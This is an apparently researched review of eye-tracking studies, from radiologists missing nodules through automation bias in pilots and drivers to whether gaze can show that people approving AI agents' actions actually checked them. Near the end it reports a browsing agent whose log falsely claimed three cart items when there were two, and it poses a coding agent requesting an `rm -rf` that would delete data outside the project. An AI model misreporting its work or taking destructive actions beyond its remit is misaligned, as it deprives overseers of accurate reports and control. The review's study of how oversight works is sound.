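The averages also suggest that nodules attract the gaze even when readers miss them. Gaze covered only 27% of the lung but about half of the missed nodules. The nodules were in random places, so gaze should have covered roughly 27% of them if they had no influence on where readers looked. Part of the gap may come from how coverage was counted, since a five-millimetre nodule spans about four slices and gaze might need to reach only one for the nodule to count. But the gap is large, and it fits the finding by DiGirolamo and colleagues that radiologists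 look slightly longer at missed nodules than at normal tissue.

### How long the gaze stayed

Dwell time should add information to coverage, which counts a glance and a four-second look the same. In the 2004 curves from Manning and colleagues, nearly 80% of positive decisions and 65% of misses involved more than a second of gaze. A look that long is therefore about 1.2 times as common for nodules the radiologist detects as for nodules they miss. If a radiologist finds 73% of nodules, learning that they looked at one for more than a second raises the chance that they reported it to 77%.

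The 80% figure covers false alarms as well as nodules, but the curves for the two were similar. The 65% is less certain because it comes from only about 36 misses. Its 95% interval runs from 49% to 78%, so the ratio could be from 1.0 to 1.6. A higher threshold might separate the groups better, because the radiologists looked on average about twice as long at the nodules they found as at those they missed. They also gave higher confidence ratings to the places they looked at for longer.

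In principle, the ratios for coverage (2.1) and dwell (1.2) could be multiplied, since the dwell figures apply to nodules that the radiologists had looked at. The product is about 2.5, which is probably too high for either CT or chest X-rays, because the coverage ratio comes from CT, the dwell ratio comes from chest X-rays, and coverage is much weaker evidence on chest X-rays.

### A long look and no report

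Dwell time is more useful for working out which unreported places on a film might contain a nodule once a radiologist has finished reading it. In Manning's curves, radiologists looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed, but at only 20% of the normal areas they correctly passed over. A missed nodule was therefore 3.25 times as likely as a normal area to be looked at for that long.

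Suppose that 5% of the unreported places contain a nodule. Out of 2,000 places, 100 would have nodules and 1,900 would be normal. Radiologists would have looked for more than a second at 65 of the nodules and 380 of the normal places. So 65 of the 445 long looks, or about 15%, would have been at a nodule. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of unreported places that contain a nodule.

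| Chance of a nodule before seeing the gaze record | After a look of more than a second | After a shorter look |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 15% | 2% |
| 20% | 45% | 10% |

A radiologist who studies a spot and doesn't report it is, on average, more likely to be wrong than one who passes it at a glance, probably because doubtful places hold people's attention and nodules are more often doubtful than normal tissue is. A long look followed by no report is therefore a reason to check again. It doesn't follow that radiologists should spend less time looking.

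This calculation's biggest weakness is that nobody matched the normal areas to the nodules for suspiciousness. Most of a chest film looks plainly normal, so radiologists pass over it quickly, but blood vessels that resemble nodules may hold their gaze just as long as nodules do. If such lookalikes got more than a second of gaze 60% of the time, the ratio between nodules and lookalikes would be only 65 to 60, and a long look would barely raise a 5% chance that a spot is a nodule. So the ratio of 3.25 can help pick out doubtful places from the whole film, but it may be nearly useless for deciding which of them are nodules.

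DiGirolamo and colleagues did match for location, and found a gap in dwell time of only 30%, compared with a nearly fivefold gap in the chest-film work summarised by Krupinski and colleagues. The studies used different images, so matching may not explain why the gaps differ. Matching for location also does not control for how suspicious a place looks. Even so, it would be risky to assume the ratio of 3.25 applies elsewhere.

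Several other choices affect the result:

- The 5% starting chance is only an illustration. The true figure depends on how many nodules there are and on how finely the film is divided, since cutting the normal lung into more places lowers the chance for each.
- Larger areas collect more gaze, so the share of normal areas with a long look depends on their size as well as on the radiologist.
- The small number of misses leaves the 3.25 uncertain. Using the 95% interval for the 65% alone, it could be between 2.4 and 3.9, which would put the final chance between 11% and 17%.
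- An unreported nodule isn't always one that the reader failed to judge correctly. In a later experiment, one expert tended to mark a single nodule on films with several, even though their gaze had reached them all.

The 2006 results from Manning and colleagues give a similar ratio of 2.5, based on about half of misses against a fifth of correct rejections. That ratio would raise a 5% chance of a miss to about 12%.

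Splitting dwell times at one second also loses information. A look of 1.1 seconds and a look of six seconds get the same ratio, although experienced readers rarely spend more than two seconds on normal areas. If 45% of misses and 5% of normal areas got more than two seconds (these figures are invented), the ratio for such a look would be 9, which would raise a 5% chance of a missed lesion to 32%. Estimating a separate ratio for each range of dwell times would be more informative, but it would require many more misses than these studies recorded.

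### Showing readers where they had looked

If places that get long looks are worth checking, showing them to radiologists should help them find more nodules. The first trial was encouraging. Circling the places that got more than a second of gaze improved residents' performance by 16%. Half of the images contained nodules, and according to Krupinski and Borah, the residents found more nodules without raising more false alarms. That is impressive if most of the circles were around normal tissue. With a 5% starting chance of a nodule, Manning's figures imply that about six normal places get long looks for every nodule that does.

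Other experiments suggest why circles help even when they aren't based on gaze. Krupinski and colleagues found that showing readers where to look before the image appeared worked better when a circle was also drawn on the image. When readers had more time to look, the circle kept their gaze closer to the tumour. Hiding the rest of the image also helped, and it helped more as the visible part shrank towards the size of the circle. *Perceptual enhancement of pulmonary nodule recognition in chest radiographs* (1994) concludes that a circle makes a nodule easier to separate from its surroundings and reduces distraction from nearby anatomy. If so, gaze is useful mainly for choosing where to draw the circles.

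*Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements* (Donovan, Manning and Crawford, 2008) reports a later trial with weaker results. The participants were ten experts, two groups of ten radiography students at different stages, and ten people with no training. A randomly chosen half of each group saw their own gaze path for ten seconds before judging the image again. The other half looked again without this feedback. Performance was measured as the probability that a person would rate a nodule higher than the most suspicious spot on a normal image.

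Feedback improved performance by an average of 3.3%. Most of this came from the less advanced students, who improved by 8.4%, and the experts did not benefit. The students who had only a second look improved by 5.3%, so feedback may have added as little as three percentage points. Only the improvement with feedback was statistically significant, but showing that feedback was better than a second look would require comparing the two improvements directly. There were also only five students in each condition.

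The feedback was also less selective than in the first trial. Donovan and colleagues circled every fixation longer than 300 milliseconds, about the length of an ordinary fixation, and overlaid the whole gaze path. Many of the circles must have marked places that nobody found suspicious. In an earlier study of wrist fractures by the same group, experts and the more advanced students did worse after feedback. The task was fairly easy, so feedback may have led people to doubt correct answers.

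Drew and Williams tried the opposite approach and showed people where they had not looked. In six experiments, 109 people searched for a faint coloured shape behind a semi-transparent picture, usually an outdoor scene. In three experiments, people could press a key to see which parts of the picture they had or hadn't looked at. In another, each part stayed greyed out until they looked at it. In the last two, people gave an answer, then saw the ten parts of the picture they had looked at the least and could change their answer.

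Only one of the six experiments found a benefit from feedback. People found 80% of the targets with it and 71% without it. When Drew and Williams repeated that experiment with more frequent targets, people found 86% with feedback and 87% without. In the original experiment, the feedback highlighted the target's location on only about 8% of the trials that had a target, and people did no better on those trials. Drew and Williams concluded that the benefit was probably a fluke. In the other five experiments, the results were about five or six times more likely if feedback made no difference than if it did, which is a likelihood ratio.

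Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, tested the same idea with targets on only 10% of trials. People tend to search quickly and incompletely when targets are rare, so the feedback had a good opportunity to help. According to Drew and Williams, it did not help in three of the four experiments.

These null results don't contradict the original 16%, because, as Drew and Williams acknowledge, highlighting neglected areas can prevent only search errors. People without medical training looking for a coloured shape may also respond differently from radiologists. The trial by Donovan and colleagues is more relevant, and it gives little reason to expect experienced radiologists to benefit from seeing their own gaze.

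Coverage feedback might still be worth trying on CT, where about half of the misses in Rubin's study were nodules that the radiologists' gaze never covered. If they had covered every nodule and still found 65% of the covered ones, they would have found 65% of all nodules instead of 49%. This is probably an upper limit, because the nodules they didn't cover may be harder to recognise, and searching the rest of the lung would take time.

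### Predicting errors by machine

Software can combine many features of gaze instead of relying on one threshold. In *Predicting diagnostic error in radiology via eye-tracking and image analytics* (2013), four residents and two breast imaging experts judged whether masses in 40 mammogram cases were likely to be malignant. Researchers trained a model to predict which judgements were wrong. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.79, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct judgement 79% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

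Models fitted to individual readers did better for the experts (0.84) than for the residents (0.67). The experts may have had more consistent habits, which would make an unusual gaze pattern easier to spot. But there were only two experts, and each judged 40 cases, so the models can't have had many errors to learn from.

A much larger study got almost the same overall result. In *Prediction of radiological decision errors from longitudinal analysis of gaze* (Anikina, Ibragimova and colleagues, 2024), four radiologists each read 1,000 chest X-rays. A neural network given the sequence of fixations and the parts of the image each radiologist had seen up to that point had an AUC of 0.78.

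With an AUC of 0.78, most flags can still be false alarms. If the risk scores for errors and for correct readings follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 70% of the errors will also flag about 30% of the correct readings, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If a radiologist makes an error in 10% of readings, a flag raises the chance of an error to 21%, so roughly four out of five flags would be false alarms. Stricter thresholds would make flags more reliable but catch fewer errors.

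It is also unclear how much of this predictive accuracy comes from gaze. A model can predict errors fairly well from image difficulty alone, because everyone makes more mistakes on difficult images. In the 2013 study, the best models used both gaze and image features, which suggests that gaze adds something. The clearest test would be to compare the same model with and without gaze data, on images and readers not used in training.

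Collaborative Radiology Expert (CoRaX), a recent system described in Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis*, uses gaze more narrowly, to help locate abnormalities that the radiologist's report leaves out. One part of the software finds these omissions by comparing the report with the chest X-ray. Another part uses the gaze record to work out where the radiologist was looking at the relevant moment, and sends them back to that region. The system's success at noticing omissions is therefore little evidence of the value of gaze.

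Awasthi and colleagues' counts show that CoRaX corrected 71 of the 93 simulated errors, or 76%. It made nine false referrals. *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that CoRaX corrected about 21% of the simulated errors, but that percentage is 71 out of all 332 abnormalities in the test set.

However, the researchers created the errors artificially, by taking reports in which radiologists had described an abnormality and deleting or negating the description. The gaze record therefore came from someone who had found the abnormality, and people usually look longer at abnormalities they find than at ones they miss. A system that can locate abnormalities from that gaze may do worse with real misses. RSNA also says that radiologists accepted almost 86% of the referrals, but Awasthi and colleagues counted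 a referral as accepted if it was correct. CoRaX has not yet been tested with radiologists in practice.

Software can also look for misses without gaze data. *Beyond the First Read* (2025) describes RADAR, a system that compares a finished reading with the X-ray. It found 78% of simulated misses, and 44% of the regions it flagged were correct. Gaze-based systems were tested on different data, so this does not show that gaze is unnecessary. But a gaze-based system would need to beat one like RADAR on the same cases, using errors that radiologists really made.

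## Looking at what a machine has marked or is controlling

In most of the experiments so far, readers had to find the lesions themselves. Many radiologists now work with computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious places on the image. A mark in the right place shows the reader where to look, so it should prevent most search errors. But the reader can still fail to recognise the lesion, or notice it and judge it harmless.

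A long look at a marked lesion is as ambiguous as a long look at an unmarked one. A reader who looks at a circled nodule for 900 milliseconds may be comparing it with nearby vessels, or may have assumed that the circle is another false alarm and barely taken in what is inside it. If nearly everyone looks at whatever the software circles, knowing that a reader looked barely helps to determine whether they evaluated the spot. Any useful information has to come from how long they looked or in what way.

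### Longer looks at marked lesions

The most encouraging results come from mammography. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists as they read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They read the examinations with and without AI software that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the software, their average AUC for telling cancer cases from normal ones rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They also looked at the lesions for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered less of the breast, 9.5% instead of 11.1%, while total reading time hardly changed.

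One would expect this if the software led radiologists to examine the right places more carefully. Gommers offers this explanation in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, suggesting that high scores prompted a second look and low scores let radiologists move on quickly.

However, the extra second of looking may not have improved their accuracy. The scores are useful information, so a radiologist who became more suspicious whenever the score was high could do better without examining the lesion any more closely. Marks can also keep people looking without making them think harder, as the circles may have done in the experiments by Krupinski and colleagues. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the radiologists detected, rose from 81.7% to 87.2% with the software, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). They still missed a cancer in 115 of 900 readings with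 the software.

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reports a smaller pilot with chest films. Three radiologists read 180 films, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers drew boxes on the films to imitate software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists that the boxes came from AI. When the box was in the right place, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes, and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also looked at more of the lung, whereas those in the mammography study looked at less of the breast. So marks don't have a consistent effect on how much of the rest of the image people look at.

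The radiologists always read the films with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later. They may have read faster the second time because they had practised, which would also shorten their looks at the nodules. Practice can't easily explain why their gaze reached the nodules sooner in the first session, so the boxes probably did attract their eyes. (An appendix gives the same figures with the two sessions swapped. The main version is more plausible, because it puts the earlier arrivals in the session with boxes.)

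The individual results are more revealing than the averages. The table compares how long each radiologist looked at correctly boxed nodules with how well each did when the boxes were wrong.

| Radiologist | Median dwell on correctly boxed nodules, without and with boxes | Correct on 12 films with an unboxed nodule, without and with boxes | Correct on 12 normal films with a false box, without and with boxes | Answers that matched the boxes |
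|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 s, 2.2 s | 7, 8 | 12, 11 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.4 s, 1.1 s | 8, 2 | 7, 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.3 s, 3.3 s | 5, 7 | 12, 10 | 77% |

Radiologist 2 followed the boxes almost everywhere, including where they were wrong. Yet this radiologist's dwell time on correctly boxed nodules nearly tripled, a larger proportional increase than either of the others had. If longer looks meant more careful checking, one would expect the radiologist with the largest increase to follow wrong boxes less often. Radiologist 2 spent only about 5 seconds on each film with boxes, compared with 13 to 15 for the other two, but was also the fastest without boxes. This is only one person and 24 films with misleading boxes, but it shows that someone can look longer at marked places and still defer to the marks.

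Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles with an AI diagnosis on the screen. The dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI (19.6 on average) than when they agreed (14.2). Both averages were higher when the AI also explained its diagnosis, at 22.7 and 16.7.

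It makes sense that people look more before overruling a machine, and this is some of the best evidence that gaze can reflect evaluation. But the dermatologists also made more fixations on difficult images, where disagreement is probably more common. The finding is also least useful for interpreting agreement, which matters most, because a dermatologist might agree after a few fixations either because the case is easy or because they trust the AI.

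### Dismissing correct marks and following wrong advice

Radiologists often reject correct marks. In *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012), eight radiologists read 300 mammography examinations with and without CAD. In 66 of them, radiologists in the clinic had missed a cancer. CAD increased sensitivity by 9.9% but also increased the rate at which the radiologists called women back by 12.1%. On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct marks.

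The study measured the radiologists' ratings but not their gaze, so it can't show how many of the ignored marks they looked at. They probably looked at most of them, since marks are meant to attract attention. If so, a gaze record would have shown them looking at the right place in most of the cases where they failed to act on a mark.

Ignoring CAD marks is often reasonable because most are false alarms. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Suppose software puts one false mark on every examination and correctly marks four of the five cancers among 1,000 women. Only about one mark in 250 would be correct. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false marks will expect the next one to be false too, and may give it only enough attention to confirm this.

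When the software is usually right, people can make the opposite mistake and accept its errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for each case, and the researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 82.3% of cases when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

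These falls overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the first figure in each pair includes any benefit from correct ones. Without suggestions, the radiologists might have scored somewhere in between. But a fall of 37 percentage points among very experienced readers would be hard to explain unless many of them adopted ratings they would otherwise have rejected. This experiment didn't record gaze either, so it can't show whether they examined the mammogram and deferred to the AI, or hardly examined it.

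Software can also help some readers and harm others. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. An average across all readers could hide both effects.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) combined wrong advice with eye tracking. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (10 of the 14) without AI, but only 39% (between five and six) with it. Memory of the first reading should have helped the readers the second time, so it can't explain the drop.

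Their gaze changed much less. On these cancers, the readers made 0.47 fixations a second without the AI and 0.44 with it. (Both rates are far below the usual three or four a second, so the software presumably counted only certain fixations.) This fall of about 6% was statistically significant, but the share of cancers found fell by nearly half. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. That may be part of the explanation, but such a small change in average gaze is weak evidence for it and would be difficult to spot in one person's record. The fixation rate also doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancers, so it can't separate search errors from lesions they looked at and rejected.

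The readers did better with false marks. On 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless, median specificity (the share of normal cases a reader correctly calls normal) rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The software displayed marks with scores as low as 10 out of 100, and readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal case with three false marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers flagged something in it without the AI, and only two did with it.

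The unmarked cancers are a particular problem for using gaze as evidence of checking. A gaze record might show that a reader looked carefully at every place the software marked. That would look like a thorough review even if the reader and the software had both missed a cancer.

People can also evaluate a case properly and then accept wrong advice because it agrees with their own mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake. The experiment didn't track their eyes, but even a complete gaze record showing that they looked carefully would not have revealed this problem, because their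 original judgement was wrong too.

### Pilots and process operators

In aviation and process control, software often does the work while a person watches for faults. This monitoring resembles supervising an AI agent more than free search does, because the person knows which displays matter and has to judge whether the machine is doing the right thing.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. During cruise, the researchers put the automatic flight system into a mode that would hold the aircraft's altitude instead of starting the planned descent. The display showed this mode, which pilots needed to change before the descent was due. Four pilots changed it, and nine of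 the other 16 looked at the mode display but took no action. Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

Presumably the four pilots who corrected the mode had also looked at it. If so, 13 pilots looked and only four of them corrected it, so learning that a pilot had looked would raise the chance that they had corrected it from 20% to 31%. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, about the same as for gaze coverage in Rubin's study of lung CT, but this figure is rough because there were so few pilots.

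As Mumaw and Billman point out, the nine pilots could have failed in different ways. Some may not have registered which mode the display showed, and others may have read it correctly without understanding what the mode would do. Sarter and colleagues tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes for this reason and found gaps in it. Someone who reads every word of a display but doesn't know what the setting will do can look attentive and still be unable to judge whether it is safe.

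Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came closer to establishing what people had taken in. They trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, whose valves and sensors sometimes failed. In the first experiment, 42 students had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault, and 14 worked without one. The system hid its readings until a student clicked on them, so the researchers could log which readings each student opened to check a diagnosis. A click is arguably better evidence of an intention to check than a fixation, which can land somewhere by accident.

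The aid made 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one, which was a planted error, meaning one that researchers insert to test whether people catch it. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it. Even so, 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings weren't too hard to interpret.

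Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. This supports using viewing time, as long as it is compared with the person's own usual time instead of a fixed threshold. But the two groups had spent similar time per reading while the aid was right, so their viewing times on those faults did not predict who would miss the error. The students who caught it probably took longer because they had noticed the contradiction, so the extra time would appear only when there was a contradiction to notice.

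In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped each of 88 students' simulations as soon as the student had responded to a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. Of the five who had opened them all, four couldn't correctly report what the readings showed. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, when it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, without giving a clear reason.

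Manzey and colleagues conclude that the four students had looked without seeing, much like the radiologists who missed the gorilla. The students might instead have read the number and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. Memory alone seems an unlikely explanation, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling what they had checked. But rejecting the diagnosis could have made the readings more memorable, so the comparison doesn't rule out misremembering.

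These students don't fit neatly into the usual account of overreliance on machines. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without consulting the evidence against it from those who follow it despite knowing that evidence. The four students had consulted the evidence but apparently didn't know what it showed. A reviewer relying on a log of their clicks would have wrongly placed them in the second group, as people who knew the aid was wrong but accepted its diagnosis.

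The table shows how much a record of looking could reveal in these experiments. The last column assumes that everyone who caught the problem looked at all the relevant information. If some didn't, the ratio would be lower.

| People supervising | Record | Failed to catch the problem | Had looked at or opened the relevant information | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Gaze | 16 of 20 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1.8 |
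| Students, first experiment | Clicks | 18 of 42 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 1.6 |
| Students, second experiment | Clicks | 11 of 88 | 5 of 11 (45%) | 2.2 |

Practice in catching errors made more difference. In the second experiment, half of the students had seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis earlier in the session. Only 2 of those 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. The students who had seen the aid fail also opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on ordinary faults, compared with 92.0% for the others. That difference is too small to explain much of the improvement, so they were probably also paying more attention to what they opened.

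### Drivers

Drivers who supervise an assistance system can look at a hazard and still fail to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After each driver had supervised a highly reliable system for half an hour, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility to supervise it.

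Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. Many probably expected the car to brake or steer by itself. But the overall figure combines the two objects, and some drivers may have seen the bag and decided that hitting it was safer than swerving. Those drivers would have been judging the hazard, not misplacing their trust in the system. This explanation is less convincing for drivers who hit the stationary car.

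Comparing supervised with manual driving helps to separate seeing a hazard from responding to it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator study of cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. Drivers began to brake or steer significantly later when supervising than when driving manually, but there was little sign that they looked at the hazards later. The researchers found one significant difference in the time to first fixation, but thought it could be a false positive. Their reason was that it appeared when a pedestrian stopped at the kerb and not when the pedestrian stepped out, although the two scenes looked the same when drivers first looked.

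So the drivers apparently saw the hazards about as soon as they would have when driving manually, but took longer to intervene. A monitoring system that checks only whether drivers are watching the road would miss this delay, and could keep their eyes on the hazard while they waited for the car to respond.

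## Judging approvals of AI agents' actions from gaze

Someone reviewing an AI agent's actions can look straight at a problem and still approve the action, just as a driver can watch a hazard and let the car continue. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent requests permission to run `rm -rf build cache ../data`, which permanently deletes three folders. The user wanted the first two deleted, but `../data` is outside the project and holds the only copy of some measurements. Three reviewers click Allow while an eye tracker records their gaze.

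- Reviewer L reads as far as `build` and clicks. The gaze never comes near `../data`, so this is a search error.
- Reviewer M's gaze crosses `../data` for 200 milliseconds on the way to the button. This is a recognition error.
- Reviewer N reads the whole command, goes back to `../data` twice and spends two seconds on it in total, then allows the command. This is a decision error.

The gaze record would be the same whether Reviewer N took `../data` for another temporary folder, didn't know that the two dots mean "one level up", or was thinking about something else. An auditor can be fairly sure that Reviewer L did not evaluate the whole command, but can't tell whether Reviewer N did.

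### Programmers who looked at the bug and missed it

The comparison with radiology is useful only if people who miss faults in code have often looked at them. In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) gave 21 programmers up to eight reports of real bugs from three large open-source programs and asked them to find the faulty line by reading the code. Even programmers who failed had fixated the faulty line without recognising it. Those who succeeded went back to the line, spent longer on it, or both.

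This resembles the results for lung nodules, including the longer looks at faults that people found. But the programmers knew that each program contained a bug, whereas someone approving an agent's action usually expects it to be harmless. The programmers also had to write down the faulty line, so they may have spent some of the extra time looking at it after recognising the problem.

A look at a particular line is even less informative when the code is short. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues recorded the eye movements of five graduate students reviewing programs of 12 to 23 lines, each with one planted defect, in *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*. The students looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time, before concentrating on particular parts. If reviewers nearly always skim the whole text first, they will fixate on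 nearly every line, whether or not they go on to think about it. The same may be true of permission requests, many of which are shorter than these programs.

How long people look at code also depends on what they believe about it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review Python files written entirely by people, but labelled some passages as the work of a language model. The label increased the time reviewers spent fixating on a passage by up to 60% for more complex code. The length of their saccades, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed. The label also included a made-up prompt, which 14 of the reviewers said they used in their review, and this may explain some of the extra time. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them,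 so the experiment can't show whether looking longer helped reviewers find faults.

In *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis*, Lopez (2025) mapped where 30 students looked while debugging Java programs and found that the maps were similar for students who answered correctly and those who didn't. This evidence is weak because the statistical test found a difference in two of the three exercises, and its published values suggest that it compared how much gaze fell in each map's squares without considering where the squares were.

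### Where text and commands differ from images

A nodule is in one place, but the meaning of a command is spread over several words. The folder name `../data` is harmless in a command that lists files, but `rm -rf ../data` deletes the folder and everything in it. To recognize the danger, the reviewer has to read both `rm -rf` and the folder name and connect them, so a fixation on the folder name alone is not enough.

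Reading in sequence gives an auditor some extra information, because it takes a minimum amount of time and people tend to jump back when something doesn't make sense. Smith and colleagues found that successful programmers jumped back more often than unsuccessful ones. They also describe earlier research in which people's eye movements responded less to a text's content and difficulty when their minds were wandering. An auditor might be able to detect this over several pages, but a one-line command gets too few fixations to show much of a pattern.

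A more serious difference is that a permission request may not show what makes the action harmful, whereas a missed lesion is always visible on the image. If the command had been `./cleanup.sh`, the reviewer could have read every character without learning which folders the script would delete. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, a 2021 study of the Chromium OS project, found that reviewers were more likely to catch vulnerabilities they could understand from a few lines of code than those that required running the code or understanding a larger part of it.

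The text on the screen can also be false. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a web-browsing agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The user read and believed this, but the cart contained two. Even a perfect recording of the user's eye movements would show careful reading and would not reveal the error.

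Sometimes the only practical way to judge an action is to test it, but tests can miss the fault too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. They found that because the agents' code is hard to review, some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct.

### Hidden defects in a coding agent's work

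Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded gaze in a situation much closer to supervising an agent. Each of 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, completed six tasks with an agent that wrote code directly into a file. The code had to pass automated checks before participants could hand it over, but the instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the checks, and in two it passed despite a planted defect. Participants resolved the planted defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 such tasks with usable outcomes.

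In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed the record of each task to see how far participants got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
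| Checked something beyond the automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

They resolved the other two defects without a targeted test. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't understand what it meant, which is equivalent to a radiologist looking at a nodule and not recognising it.

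These counts suggest that auditors should consider what someone checked rather than whether they checked. Participants did some extra checking in all 28 tasks where they resolved the defect, but also in 37 of the 43 where they didn't. They therefore resolved the defect in 43% of the tasks with extra checking, only slightly more than the 39% for all tasks. They resolved it in 74% of the tasks where they produced evidence capable of revealing it.

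Gaze was not a reliable marker of success. Across all the tasks, participants made fewer fixations per minute when they resolved the defect (147) than when they didn't (167). But the 16 people who resolved one hidden defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. After adjusting for time on task and other factors, the odds ratio was 1.67, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 3.22. The interval includes 1, which would mean no association, so the data are compatible with a useful signal or with none.

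Time on task had a much stronger association with success, with an odds ratio of 5.32 (2.50 to 11.35). Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. However, some of the extra time is a result of catching the defect, because participants then had to fix it and run the checks again. Time is also hard to compare between tasks. Participants spent the least time on the billing task, an average of 6.1 minutes compared with longer averages on the other five, but resolved its defect in 9 of 12 attempts. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times and resolved its defect in 1 of 12 attempts. If an auditor had required seven minutes of review for every task, the average time on the class-times task would have met the requirement and the average on the billing task would not.

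Asking participants how confident they were would not have exposed most of the failures, because in 34 of the 43 (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few companies have eye trackers on every desk, so an auditor may have to use cursor movements or the time a request spent on the screen. These indicate attention less reliably than gaze does, because a cursor can sit still while someone reads, and a request can stay open while the reviewer is away. In this study, the distance and speed of cursor movements did not distinguish success from failure. Participants did spend more of their time not typing when they resolved the defect (62%) than when they did not (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking, but daydreaming would also add to the time without typing.

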